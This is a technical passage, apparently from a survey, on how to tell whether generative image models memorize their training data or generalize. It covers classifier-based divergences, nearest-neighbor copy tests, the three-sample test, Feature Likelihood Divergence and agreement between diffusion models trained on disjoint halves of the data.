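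A large critic can also memorize the held-out images, which biases the score upward. To see whether this changes how models rank, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs with different settings and scored each against 10,000 test images and against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that memorization has little effect on rankings among GANs, but the experiment included no other kind of model.

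They also tracked a large GAN as it trained on 50,000 images, training new critics from scratch every 2,000 steps. The divergence from test images kept falling, so the GAN was still improving, but it was also overfitting, because that divergence stayed well above the divergence from training images.

The benchmark seems to favor GANs. On CIFAR-10, where lower scores are better, the best GAN scored 12.97 and copying the training set scored 14.62, while PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, scored 16.17 and a variational autoencoder 18.11. Gulrajani and colleagues suggest that the GAN may have won because its training objective resembles the measure. Held-out likelihood would rank PixelCNN++ far above copying, which has infinite log-loss. Scoring worse than copying on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to generalize.

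The score also depends on the critic's architecture and training schedule. Scores from fifty repeated evaluations of one GAN varied by only about 0.5%, but scores from different implementations are not comparable. The evaluator can also choose a critic to control what the score emphasizes. For example, a convolutional critic is largely insensitive to where in an image a pattern occurs, which suits photographs.

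### The smallest set that fools a measure

Thanh-Tung and Tran turned the memorization experiment into a general test of evaluation measures. For each measure, they look for the smallest subset of the training data that a model could copy and still score at least as well as a model that copies all of it. If that subset is small, the measure gives little protection against memorization.

| Measure | Smallest set that fools it |
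|---|---|
| Inception Score | One image per class, if the classifier is perfect |
| Precision and recall from clusters | One image per cluster, repeated to match the cluster's share of test images |
| Precision and recall from nearest neighbors | The two training images farthest apart |
| Neural net divergence | Depends on the critic |

These are worst cases, but some can arise by accident. In one experiment, a GAN trained with too high a learning rate produced very poor digits but had a nearest-neighbor recall of 1. A model is much less likely to produce one good image for each cluster in the right proportions by chance.

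For the neural net divergence, they had to find the size by experiment. They used MNIST handwritten digits and a critic with three hidden layers of 512 units each. The model was the noisy copier, which stored between 1,000 and 60,000 digits. The copier generated new samples throughout the critic's training, as Gulrajani and colleagues recommend.

Without noise, storing more digits improved the score, as it should. But adding noise improved it more than adding digits did. At the highest noise level, the digits were still recognizable, and a model with 1,000 stored digits scored far better than a noiseless model with 60,000. The critic also gave the same score to 10,000 and 60,000 stored digits at that level.

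Thanh-Tung and Tran explain this as fake diversity. A clean copier repeats the same images, so the critic can memorize each one. A noisy copier never produces the same image twice, and its output looked as varied to this critic as that of a model whose images differ far more in content. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A critic could also recognize generated images by the noise on a digit's plain background, without memorizing anything. A different critic, such as a convolutional one, might have done so.

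They address this by generating a fixed number of samples before training the critic. The critic then sees each noisy image many times and can learn it, because noise no longer produces endless new images. With 60,000 fixed samples, more noise made the score worse, as it should.

The repair fails if the fixed number of samples is only 60,000, because a resampler can again score as well as a perfect model by returning each of the 60,000 training digits once. The number therefore has to be well above the size of the training set, but small enough for the critic to learn individual images.

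Real GANs turned out to add little noise. When Thanh-Tung and Tran trained GANs on random subsets of MNIST, the fixed-sample score was only slightly higher than the original. The original procedure may therefore be adequate for ordinary GANs, even though a deliberately noisy model can defeat it.

They then compared five kinds of GAN. The GAN with the best cluster-based precision and recall was also the one whose fixed-sample divergence began to rise late in training, which they interpret as overfitting. However, they report that divergence from the training images always followed the same trend as divergence from the test images. A model that is memorizing should get closer to its training images, so the rise may instead reflect a loss of quality or variety.

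### Penalizing abrupt changes

Because a divergence alone can give a good score to a model that has memorized its training data, Thanh-Tung and Tran proposed adding a term for the model's complexity. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. A lookup table explains its training data perfectly but requires a long description.

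Their measure applies to models that turn a random vector, called a latent code, into a data point, such as GANs and variational autoencoders. As the latent code moves steadily from one value to another, the output traces a path. Suppose the data fill a line segment of length 1. A generator that has learned the whole segment moves its output along it at a constant speed of 1. A generator that has memorized only the two endpoints keeps its output near one end, crosses to the other during perhaps 1% of the latent code's movement, and stays there. Both outputs travel a distance of 1, so path length does not distinguish the generators, but the second output reaches a speed of about 100.

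The complexity of a generator is the highest speed on such a path, averaged over random pairs of latent codes. The full measure, for which lower is better, is

α × (divergence between training data and generated data) + complexity,

where α is a positive weight. A generator that memorizes has a small divergence but high complexity. The one-image model has zero complexity but a large divergence, provided that the divergence is sensitive to lost variety.

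On MNIST, complexity distinguished between GANs that had nearly the same average path length. It was lowest for a GAN trained with an extra penalty on uneven speed. That GAN also had a good fixed-sample divergence, and its images changed smoothly from one digit to another. Its low complexity is weak support for the measure, though, because the penalty directly discouraged the abrupt changes that complexity counts.

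The free weight α is a serious limitation. Suppose one generator has a divergence of 1 and a complexity of 10, and another has 3 and 5. The second has the better (lower) score when α = 1, 8 against 11, but the first does when α = 5, 15 against 20. Thanh-Tung and Tran give no method for choosing α and did not test its effect in practice. The difference between two models' scores is independent of α only when their divergences are equal.

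The measure also assumes that a continuous path of real data connects any two data points. If real images fall into separate groups, a perfect generator has to jump between them, and the measure penalizes those jumps. The experiments used small, fully connected GANs on MNIST, so they do not show how the measure behaves for modern image generators.

### What fresh classifiers find in modern images

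Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the classifier test to GANs trained on images of bedrooms and faces. Classifiers working from raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good or bad the generated images looked, because the GANs left faint checkerboard patterns. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then switched to features from a pretrained network, which gave usable rankings of the GANs but made the results depend again on the choice of features.

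In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models fail only because of such small artifacts. They removed more and more information from real and generated images and trained new classifiers at each stage. For faces, they compared 70,000 photographs from FFHQ with 70,000 images from each of three generators. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier.

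| What the classifier sees | StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | VD VAE (a variational autoencoder) | Latent diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| A single pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Heavily blurred image | 74.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

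Checkerboard patterns cannot explain these results, because neither 16-by-16-pixel images nor lists of landmark positions preserve such patterns. The 16-by-16 row implies a total variation distance of at least 0.72 for StyleGAN2 and 0.47 for the diffusion model, since discarding information cannot increase the distance. Even the 52.6% accuracy for a single pixel is far above chance, because the standard deviation with 28,000 test images is 0.3 percentage points. Rafi and colleagues nevertheless treat accuracies of 50% to 55% as close to chance.

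They conclude that generated images are much further from real ones than people usually think. However, high accuracy shows that a difference is easy to detect, and is only weak evidence of how much it matters. In the same paper, classifiers separated MNIST digits from slightly blurred or faintly noisy versions more than 90% of the time, although the two looked almost identical. The facial landmark result is better evidence of a difference that matters, because it concerns how the features of the face are arranged.

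Another experiment compared ImageNet photographs with images from text-to-image models. From a single pixel, a classifier reached 68.6% accuracy against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 58.7% against Midjourney. These models were not trained to reproduce ImageNet, so part of the difference comes from the data sets rather than from how well the models generalized.

One could in principle rank models by how much information must be removed before their images become indistinguishable from real ones, with less removal indicating a better model. Rafi and colleagues note that this would take far more computation than FID, since every stage requires new classifiers.

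A classifier's failure to separate generated data from real data is harder to interpret than a success. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that a researcher can make a generative model score well by putting too little effort into the classifier. One precaution is to train classifiers of several sizes, as in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), which uses discriminators with about 40,000, 520,000 and 11 million parameters. If accuracy keeps rising with size, the smaller classifiers were too weak to support any conclusion about the generative model.

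Stronger classifiers do not help measure generalization if the real images come from the generator's training data. The FFHQ photographs came from the collection used to train the three generators, so a program that returned random images from this collection would have passed every test in the table.

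## Tests for copied training data

A copying test compares generated samples with the training set. In the informal version, researchers show a few generated images next to their nearest training images. Van den Burg and Williams object that a handful of samples without close matches cannot rule out heavy memorization elsewhere. They also found near-copies of training images among the samples shown in several published papers.

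Whether a generated sample is suspiciously close to the training set depends on how close fresh real data would be. In the earlier Gaussian example, a new draw is about 75 from the nearest of 50,000 training examples, so a sample at a distance of 5 is almost certainly a copy. In two dimensions, most new draws are within a few hundredths of a training example, so a distance of 0.01 is ordinary. Copying tests differ mainly in where they get the baseline distance for fresh data.

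Copies can also be inexact. Flow-matching models at their optimum reproduce training examples exactly. *Generation Properties of Stochastic Interpolation Under Finite Training Set* (Li, Lin and Yu, 2025) proves that in a wider family of models, which includes diffusion models, the copies have Gaussian noise added if the sampling procedure adds randomness along the way. Some ordinary models would therefore become noisy copiers if training fully succeeded.

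### The nearest-neighbor ratio

The simplest formal test, which Pai and colleagues used to count memorized images, takes the rest of the training set as its baseline. For a generated sample x, it computes

r(x) = (distance to the closest training example) / (distance to the second closest)

and counts x as a copy if r(x) is below 1/3. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, credit this cutoff to Yoon and colleagues, who found that it agrees with what people regard as a copy. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses it.

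If the data have intrinsic dimension d and roughly constant density near each sample x, the test flags about 3^(−d) of a perfect model's samples. Let R be the distance from x to the second-closest training example. The closest example is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. The test flags x if the closest example is within R/3, and a ball of that radius has (1/3)^d of the volume. The false alarm rate is therefore about 33% in one dimension, 11% in two and 0.002% in ten, so false alarms are common for simple data but negligible for photographs.

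*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024) reports that the test flagged 80% of the rows that one diffusion model generated for the Magic data set. By chance, the test would flag at most about a third of the generated rows, even if the data were one-dimensional.

In high dimensions the risk is that the test misses copies. Consider the noisy copier in the Gaussian example, with noise of standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. The squared distance from its output to the stored example is about s²d, and the squared distance to any other example is about (2 + s²)d. The ratio is therefore

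r ≈ s / √(2 + s²),

which is below 1/3 when s is below 0.5. The test catches even quite noisy copies.

Suppose a model copies exactly half of the coordinates from a training example and draws the rest independently. The sample's squared distance to that example is about d, compared with 2d for the other examples, so the ratio of distances is about √(1/2), or 0.71, and the sample passes the test. It would fail only if the model copied more than eight ninths of the coordinates, even though an independent draw would not match a training example exactly in 1,536 coordinates. For photographs, copying half of the coordinates is roughly like reproducing a person from a training image against a new background.

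The test can also miss copies when the training set contains duplicates. If the set has two nearly identical versions of a picture, a perfect copy of that picture is about equally close to both, and the ratio can be near 1. This is a problem because models are more likely to generate images that appear several times in the training data, as van den Burg and Williams note.

The cutoff is a convention. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) requires only that the nearest example be 1.5 times closer than the next, a ratio below 2/3. The half-copier would also pass this test. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that memorization has no single operational definition, which makes it hard to choose comparable thresholds for different models.

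Within one experimental setup, though, the ratio shows clear trends. Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 and tested 10,000 generated images at a time. The test flagged none at any point in training when the model used all 50,000 training images, but it flagged over 90% when the model used 1,000 training images and ten times the usual number of passes through the data.

They then estimated the largest training set for which at least 90% of the output was copied. It was about 1,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels, slightly over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. High dimension makes generalization harder to verify, but it also makes memorization harder, at least for this network. Widening the network raised the limit at 32 by 32 from about 1,000 to about 5,000.

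In one experiment, giving each of the 50,000 training images a random label raised the share of copies from zero to over 65%. Training set size alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will copy.

### Counting duplicates in a batch

A model can have few distinct outputs without copying any training image. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test for this based on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday:

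1. Generate a batch of M images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If a model has N equally likely outputs, the probability of at least one duplicate is about

1 − exp(−M² / 2N).

This reaches 50% when N is about 0.72 M², so the number of distinct outputs is on the order of the batch size squared.

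For two GANs trained on CelebA's roughly 200,000 face photographs, batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Arora and Zhang conclude that these models could produce fewer than about 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. The birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000. Batches of 640 contained duplicates 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000, reasonably close to the first estimate. A third GAN reached the same duplicate rate only with batches of 1,000, which suggests up to a million faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and 500 for airplanes.

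The duplicated CIFAR-10 images did not resemble their nearest training images, so the problem was a lack of variety, not copying. The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before leveling off. This fits the theorem of Arora, Ge and colleagues that a discriminator of limited size cannot detect limited variety, although the experiment was rough.

The estimate assumes that all outputs are equally likely. A model that returns one particular image 10% of the time, but has unlimited variety otherwise, would still produce duplicates in batches of 20 samples. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance is itself a failure. The test also requires sharp images. They could not apply it to a variational autoencoder because its faces were too blurry to judge whether two were the same.

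Here too, the number of duplicates among generated images needs to be compared with the number in real data. CelebA shows only about 11,000 different people, so a batch of 400 real photographs contains at least seven pairs of the same person on average. The result therefore depends on how strictly the inspector defines a duplicate. A model can also pass the test while producing only a tiny fraction of the possible images. A batch of 10,000 images without duplicates suggests that the model has more than about 100 million outputs, but 10^50 images might be possible.

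*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* compares each generated image with the training set and with a second set of generated images four times as large. An image close to a training example counts as memorized, one close only to other generated images counts as spurious, and one close to neither counts as generalized. As the training set grows, spurious images become more common when memorization gives way to generalization, then become rare again.

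### Ranking distances against held-out data

Meehan and colleagues take the baseline from held-out data. Their three-sample test asks whether generated samples are closer to the training set than held-out samples are:

1. For each of n held-out points and m generated points, find the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Count the pairs, one point of each kind, in which the generated point is farther away. Call this number U.
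3. Compare U with its expected value for a perfect model, which is half of all mn pairs:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

Suppose three held-out points have distances of 5, 7 and 8, and three generated points have distances of 2, 3 and 6. The generated point is farther in only one of the nine pairs (6 against 5), so U is 1 and Z is −1.5. With more than about 20 points of each kind, Z approximately follows a standard Gaussian for a perfect model. A value below −5 is then overwhelming evidence that the generated samples are too close to the training data.

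The test reduces each image to a single number, so its precision doesn't depend on dimension. With 10,000 points of each kind, the measured share of pairs is almost certainly within 0.03 of the true share. The test can therefore separate the perfect model from both the resampler and the noisy copier using a held-out set of practical size, which the Wasserstein distance and FID fail to do. It can do this because it measures only closeness to one known set of points.

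The table gives approximate results for the Gaussian example with 50,000 training examples.

| Model | Distance to nearest training example | Nearest-neighbor ratio | Pairs in which the generated point is farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 75 | Nearly 1 | 50% |
| Noisy copier, s = 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.07 | 0% |
| Half-copier | 55 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Gaussian that is 5% too narrow | 73 | Nearly 1 | About 1% |

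The three-sample test detects the half-copier, which the ratio test misses. But it gives almost as strong a result for the last model, which stores no examples. That model's points are slightly closer to the center and therefore to the training set. So a very negative Z can come from lost variety instead of copying.

In their largest experiment, Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, an ImageNet generator with a truncation setting that trades variety for quality. Generated images were closer to the training set than test images were, except at settings near maximum variety. They interpret this as copying, but a general loss of variety could produce the same pattern.

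Simpler models give clearer evidence. A kernel density estimator fitted to two-dimensional data returned nearly exact training examples when its kernels were made narrow enough. FID, precision and recall hardly changed as the kernels narrowed below the best width, while the three-sample score fell sharply. For variational autoencoders trained on MNIST, the score fell as the networks became wider, but the gap between training and held-out likelihood bounds showed no such trend.

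A model can also copy in one region and produce poor samples in another, so the two errors cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters, compute Z in each and average the results. For one autoencoder, Z was −8.54 in one region of the digits and +3.30 in another. Smaller clusters would reveal more, but each needs at least 20 held-out points. For BigGAN, they had only 50 test images per category, so they could use just three clusters.

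Copied points and badly placed ones can also cancel each other out within a cluster. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mixed the two on a data set of two half-moons. When copies were a small share of the output, the three-sample test missed them even in the cluster that looked most suspicious. An algorithm that examined the surroundings of each training example separately did detect them.

A simpler variant measures the distance from each generated sample to both the training set and the held-out set. If the two sets are the same size, a perfect model's samples are closer to the training set half the time. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) reports that, after matching the sizes of the two sets, 49.8% and 50.0% of the samples from two diffusion models of brain measurements were closer to the training set. Without this matching, even a perfect model's samples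 would be closer to a training image about 83% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

### A study of three-dimensional shapes

Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, show how the three-sample test works in practice. They first needed a distance that recognizes copied shapes, so they tested seven on 133 shapes generated by models that generalized poorly. Light Field Distance, an older method that compares an object's silhouettes from ten viewpoints, retrieved a nearly identical training shape most often.

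They then tested models that generate chairs, using 100 generated and 100 held-out shapes for each model. The last column shows their scores converted into shares of pairs.

| Model | Z | Pairs in which the generated chair is farther |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, unconditional | −7.02 | 21% |
| LAS-Diffusion, by category | −4.93 | 30% |
| Wavelet Generation | −1.35 | 44% |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 4.56 | 69% |
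| Michelangelo | 9.25 | 88% |

The researchers saw near-replicas of training chairs from the models with negative scores and new shapes from the last two, which agrees with the ranking. But a score of 9.25 is no better than zero, because a perfect model's chairs would be farther from the training set than held-out chairs are only half the time. Poor samples can also be far from every training shape, so Pu and colleagues compare Z only between models with similar quality on held-out data.

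Scores from different sample sizes are not comparable either. In later experiments with 2,500 shapes of each kind, the baseline model had a Z of −3.12, which corresponds to 47% of pairs and much weaker copying than the same score would indicate with 100 shapes.

A toy example shows why the Fréchet distance, the usual quality score, cannot replace the three-sample test. The researchers drew training and held-out points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. They then compared two sets of generated points, one placed next to training points and the other drawn afresh from the same Gaussian. The Fréchet distance to the training set was nearly the same for both, at 0.11 for the copies and 0.10 for the fresh points, but the three-sample score was −3.74 for the copies and −0.04 for the fresh points.

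Most worryingly, the choice of distance can reverse the result. Pu and colleagues also trained an image model on pictures of the same objects. With features from SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, its Z was −8.71, which indicates strong memorization. With features from DINOv2, the same pictures had a Z of +8.58, which indicates that they were unusually far from the training set. The sign also changed for the shape model, from −5.60 with Light Field Distance to +15.70 with DINOv2. A reported score therefore means little without evidence that the distance recognizes copies, such as the test Pu and colleagues ran with 133 shapes.

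With the distance fixed, the researchers found that more detailed captions and more varied training data increased copying. Gu and colleagues, however, had found that variety slightly reduced copying on small subsets of CIFAR-10. Randomly rotating the training shapes reduced copying, changing Z from −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality. Most of these scores come from shapes generated with captions from the training set, which the researchers acknowledge may make even a model that generalizes appear to copy.

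### Fitting a density around generated samples

Held-out likelihood exposes the noisy copier, but many models provide no likelihood. Jiralerspong and colleagues approximate one from samples. Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) works as follows:

1. Map generated, training and held-out images into a feature space, usually that of DINOv2.
2. Place a Gaussian on each generated sample.
3. Choose a separate width for each Gaussian so that the mixture gives the training examples the highest possible likelihood.
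4. Compute the likelihood of the held-out images under this mixture:

FLD = −(100/d) × (average log-likelihood of held-out images) − C,

where d is the number of features and C is a constant that makes a perfect model score about zero. Lower is better.

Step 3 detects copies. If a Gaussian is fitted to only one training example, at distance δ, its best width is δ/√d. For a copy with noise level s, δ is about s√d, so the best width is about s. The Gaussian is then so narrow that it gives almost no probability to held-out images. An ordinary Parzen estimate doesn't penalize copies this way because it uses the same width for every sample.

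The spikes also identify individual copies. Jiralerspong and colleagues rank generated images by the highest likelihood that each image's Gaussian assigns to any training example. Every CIFAR-10 model they examined this way produced some near-copies, often of one car that appears several times in the training set. The ratio test could easily miss copies of that car.

One comparison of copying tests started with images from PFGM++, a model related to diffusion models, and gradually replaced them with altered copies of training images. The gap between FLD on training images and FLD on held-out images was the only measure that responded consistently to every kind of alteration. The three-sample test missed the most heavily altered copies and detected the others only when they made up a substantial share of the images.

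The two tests give conflicting results on unaltered output from real models. For PFGM++ on CIFAR-10, the FLD gap was −0.35, which indicates overfitting, but the three-sample score was +32.79, which does not. Every model in the comparison had a three-sample score above 20. This is probably because small flaws in most generated images move them farther from all real images, so averaging the distances hides the copies. The FLD gap is less affected because such flaws lower the likelihood of both training and held-out images. However, a gap can have causes other than copying, such as a mild bias toward the training data.

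Copying has little effect on the overall FLD score. Suppose a model replaces half of its good samples with copies and the remaining Gaussians stay the same. The likelihood of each held-out image falls by at most half, which adds at most 0.69 nats to the log-loss. With 2,048 features, this raises FLD by at most about 0.03, while the two best CIFAR-10 models differ by 1.00. Jiralerspong and colleagues also found that FLD depends most on fidelity, then on variety and least on novelty, unless every sample is a copy. They defend this order by arguing that a model that sometimes copies is still useful if it also produces new images.

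### Memorized examples despite good held-out likelihood

Van den Burg and Williams measure memorization by how much an example's log-likelihood drops when the model is trained without it. This score requires no generated samples. Retraining once for each example would take far too much computation, so they split the data into ten parts, leave out one part at a time, and repeat this with ten different splits. Each example's score compares its log-likelihood under models trained with and without it.

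Researchers trained variational autoencoders on MNIST at two learning rates. At the lower rate, one digit had a log-likelihood of about −178 when it was left out of the training set and −97 when it was included, so including it raised its likelihood by a factor of about 10^35. Its likelihood was then typical of its class. This happened even though training and held-out losses stayed close together, which is often taken as evidence against memorization.

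Such cases are too rare to change the averages much. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits each gained 80 nats, the average training log-likelihood would rise by only 0.13 nats, and the held-out average need not change. At the higher learning rate, large scores appeared before any gap between the losses, so stopping training early would not fully prevent memorization.

Memorized examples were not always unusual. Among face photographs, more than half of the 5% with the highest memorization scores had ordinary likelihoods when they were in the training set. The scores also did not correlate strongly with a nearest-neighbor test. That test depends on which samples the model produces and on whether the distance is meaningful, while the score depends only on likelihood.

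In *Carré du champ flow matching*, Bamberger, Jones and colleagues (2025) illustrate local memorization with a model trained on two circles of different sizes, with eight training points on each. Late in training, the model had learned the small circle, but on the large one, where the training points were farther apart, it only reproduced those points. To avoid missing such regions, they calculate the share of copies separately for each training point before averaging.

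The score of van den Burg and Williams requires likelihoods, or good approximations to them, and 100 training runs, which are infeasible for the largest models. There is also no agreed value above which a score is too high.

### Image generators and language models in use

Copying occurs in deployed image generators as well as in small experiments. Gu and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who extracted near-copies of a few training images from Stable Diffusion. Because the researchers were looking for copies, their results do not show how often copying happens in normal use.

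For language models, closeness is an even poorer guide to copying, because real documents share names, quotations and stock phrases. Van den Burg and Williams describe a test with a built-in baseline. If the training data contain the words "my social security number is" followed by a particular number, the test compares how often the model completes the sentence with that number and how often with a comparable one. A model that has learned only the format should produce both about equally often.

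Morris and colleagues (2025) try to separate memorization from generalization by measuring how many bits of information about its training data a language model stores per parameter. This measure is closely related to the likelihood-based score, because a gain of 80 nats on one example saves about 115 bits when the model compresses it. It is hard to determine how much of the saving comes from that example and how much from patterns it shares with other text.

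### Rare copies and missing variety

Tests based on averages can easily miss rare copying. Suppose a model copies a training image 1% of the time and is otherwise perfect. In the three-sample test, the generated image is farther away in 49.5% of pairs instead of 50%. With 10,000 images of each kind, that is 1.2 standard deviations below the expected value, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The ratio test would flag all 100 copies.

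For judging generalization, the model should pass the three-sample test, because its total variation distance from p is only about 0.01. But the copies can still violate someone's privacy, for example if one of them is a medical scan. Even tests of individual samples can miss such a copy, because a scan that appears once in a million outputs has only a 1% chance of being among 10,000 samples. A likelihood-based score could still reveal it.

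Copying tests do not measure coverage. The earlier model that learns only one of two Gaussians passes the three-sample test if the Gaussians are similar, because its samples are then as far from the training set as held-out samples are. A model that generates pure noise also passes, since noise is far from every training image.

Meehan and colleagues therefore add a separate check that compares each cluster's share of the generated points with its share of the held-out points. For the earlier model that generates too many cats, the difference is more than 19 standard errors with 1,000 generated and 1,000 held-out pictures. The check measures only these shares, so a model could generate the same few cats repeatedly without changing the result.

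## Comparing models trained on separate halves of the data

A resampler's output changes completely when its training set changes, whereas a model that has learned p should hardly change at all. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, turned this contrast into a test for diffusion models:

1. Split a collection of images into two sets that share no images.
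2. Train a separate network of the same design on each set.
3. Give both models the same random noise, and let each turn it into an image.
4. Measure how similar the two images are.

They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two images that differ only by a positive scale factor and 0 for two images at right angles to each other.

In the main experiment, the networks had 7.6 million parameters and learned from CelebA faces at 80 by 80 pixels, with between 1 and 100,000 faces in each set after the researchers removed near-duplicates. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced its own training images, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the closest image in either training set. Photographs of bedrooms gave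 the same pattern. With a second network design and smaller bedroom pictures, 20,000 images per set were enough for the two networks to produce nearly identical images.

For some noise inputs, however, the two models' images began to differ about halfway through denoising and ended up as different faces.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that the two training sets share only the distribution they came from, so a function that both networks learned cannot depend on particular examples. They consider such agreement stronger evidence of generalization than equal average error on training and held-out images, which their networks also reached at 100,000 images. Wang and colleagues, who proved the linear guarantee for mixtures of low-rank Gaussians, also cite such agreement as evidence that diffusion models approximate the true distribution accurately.

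### Why the comparison needs few samples

Images from two perfect models are normally far apart because they are independent draws. Feeding both models the same noise removes this randomness. Two perfect diffusion models then produce the same image, so any distance between the images comes from a difference between the models.

The test compares two functions at inputs the evaluator chooses, instead of estimating a distance to an unknown distribution. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 noise inputs the standard error of its average is at most about 0.03, whatever the dimension. The evaluator can generate more inputs as needed and doesn't need held-out images. However, the test requires training a second model, and each model can use only half the data.

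The comparison makes sense for diffusion models because p determines what the denoiser should compute. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a real image to get a noisy image y. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error, f\*, returns the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. There is only one such function for each p. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also show that a denoiser f close to f\* gives a distribution q close to p:

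KL(p, q) ≤ ∫ [error of f − error of f\*] σ⁻³ dσ,

where each error is the average squared error on noisy versions of true data, and the integral runs over all noise levels. The error of f\* is unknown, so a held-out denoising error, like a log-loss, does not show by itself how far a model is from p.

GANs and variational autoencoders have no such unique function. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) points out that one can freely rotate the random input vectors of these models. Two models could therefore have identical distributions and still turn the same vector into different images.

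### Which noise the models must share

Many diffusion models start from noise and add fresh noise at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the published face models to find out which noise produces the agreement. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 when both models received the same sequence of added noise and 0.02 when they received different sequences. The starting noise hardly mattered. With a shared sequence, the similarity was 0.93 when the starting noise was the same and 0.89 when it differed.

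An evaluator who gives two nearly identical models the same starting noise, but different noise at later steps, could therefore conclude that the models disagree. This problem does not arise with samplers that add no noise after the start, and Wang and colleagues also found strong agreement with those samplers.

A second result is more troubling for the test, because it shows that two models can evidently agree long before either has learned p well. Emmerling and colleagues trained two models on 500 butterfly pictures each, and these also produced very similar images from the same noise sequence, although the face experiments suggest that 500 images are too few for this. One likely reason is that the butterfly models made only 50 passes through their data, compared with 1,000 for the face models, and so had little time to memorize it. They also denoised poorly, and their estimates of the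 clean image remained very noisy in the early steps.

### Shared errors

A denoiser's error has two parts. Let f₁ and f₂ be denoisers trained on independent data sets of the same size, and let f̄ be the average denoiser over all such data sets. At any noisy image,

average of ‖f₁ − f₂‖² = 2V

average of ‖f₁ − f\*‖² = V + ‖f̄ − f\*‖²,

where V is the variance, the average squared distance of a trained denoiser from f̄. The second term in the second line is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training sets. It cancels when one model is subtracted from the other.

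Two different denoisers cannot both equal f\*, so disagreement proves that at least one is wrong. Agreement shows only that the variance is small, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge by defining generalization as near-zero variance and treating bias separately.

Maillard and Goldt point to models that miss the same modes. Suppose half of all real pictures show cats and half show dogs. Two separately trained models draw perfect cats and perfect dogs, but each produces a dog only once in a million pictures. Given the same noise, they almost always return the same cat, so their average similarity is close to 1. Yet each model's total variation distance from p is 0.5, and its KL divergence is 6.2 nats.

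Errors like this can come from the network design or the training method, which both models share. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, models trained on separate halves of the circle images would probably have made the same mistake about how red the circles are.

Wang and colleagues provide a striking example with real faces. They trained two kinds of network on separate sets of 30,000 FFHQ photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, and the outputs agreed across both training sets and network designs. They then replaced the networks with a formula that uses only the mean and covariance of each training set:

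f(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ).

This is the ideal denoiser if the images follow a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. (I is the identity matrix.) Its outputs for the two training sets were nearly identical, and more consistent than those of the networks. A single Gaussian is a crude model of faces, so this denoiser has a larger bias than the networks, even though it did better on the agreement test.

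The formula's outputs also looked like those of the networks, which suggests that much of the networks' agreement comes from similar means and covariances in the two sets. When Wang and colleagues split the images so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed much less. But across individual images, similarity to the Gaussian prediction correlated only weakly (0.24) with how well the networks agreed, so it does not explain all of the agreement.

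Measuring bias requires data for which the ideal denoiser is known. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used several such data sets, with 100,000 training images in each of the following cases:

- **Smooth regions with smooth edges.** As the noise decreased, the network's error fell at nearly the best possible rate.
- **Disks.** Five numbers determine each picture: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. An ideal denoiser would keep only the five corresponding directions when there is little noise. The network kept additional ones, so it removed too little of the noise.
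- **Shuffled faces.** The researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random order. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on shuffled and ordinary faces, since it could undo the rearrangement. The network did much worse on the shuffled ones.

The network's design evidently suits ordinary photographs better than shuffled ones. The high quality of the generated faces also suggests low bias, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that good-looking images do not guarantee low bias.

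### A Gaussian example with one dominant direction

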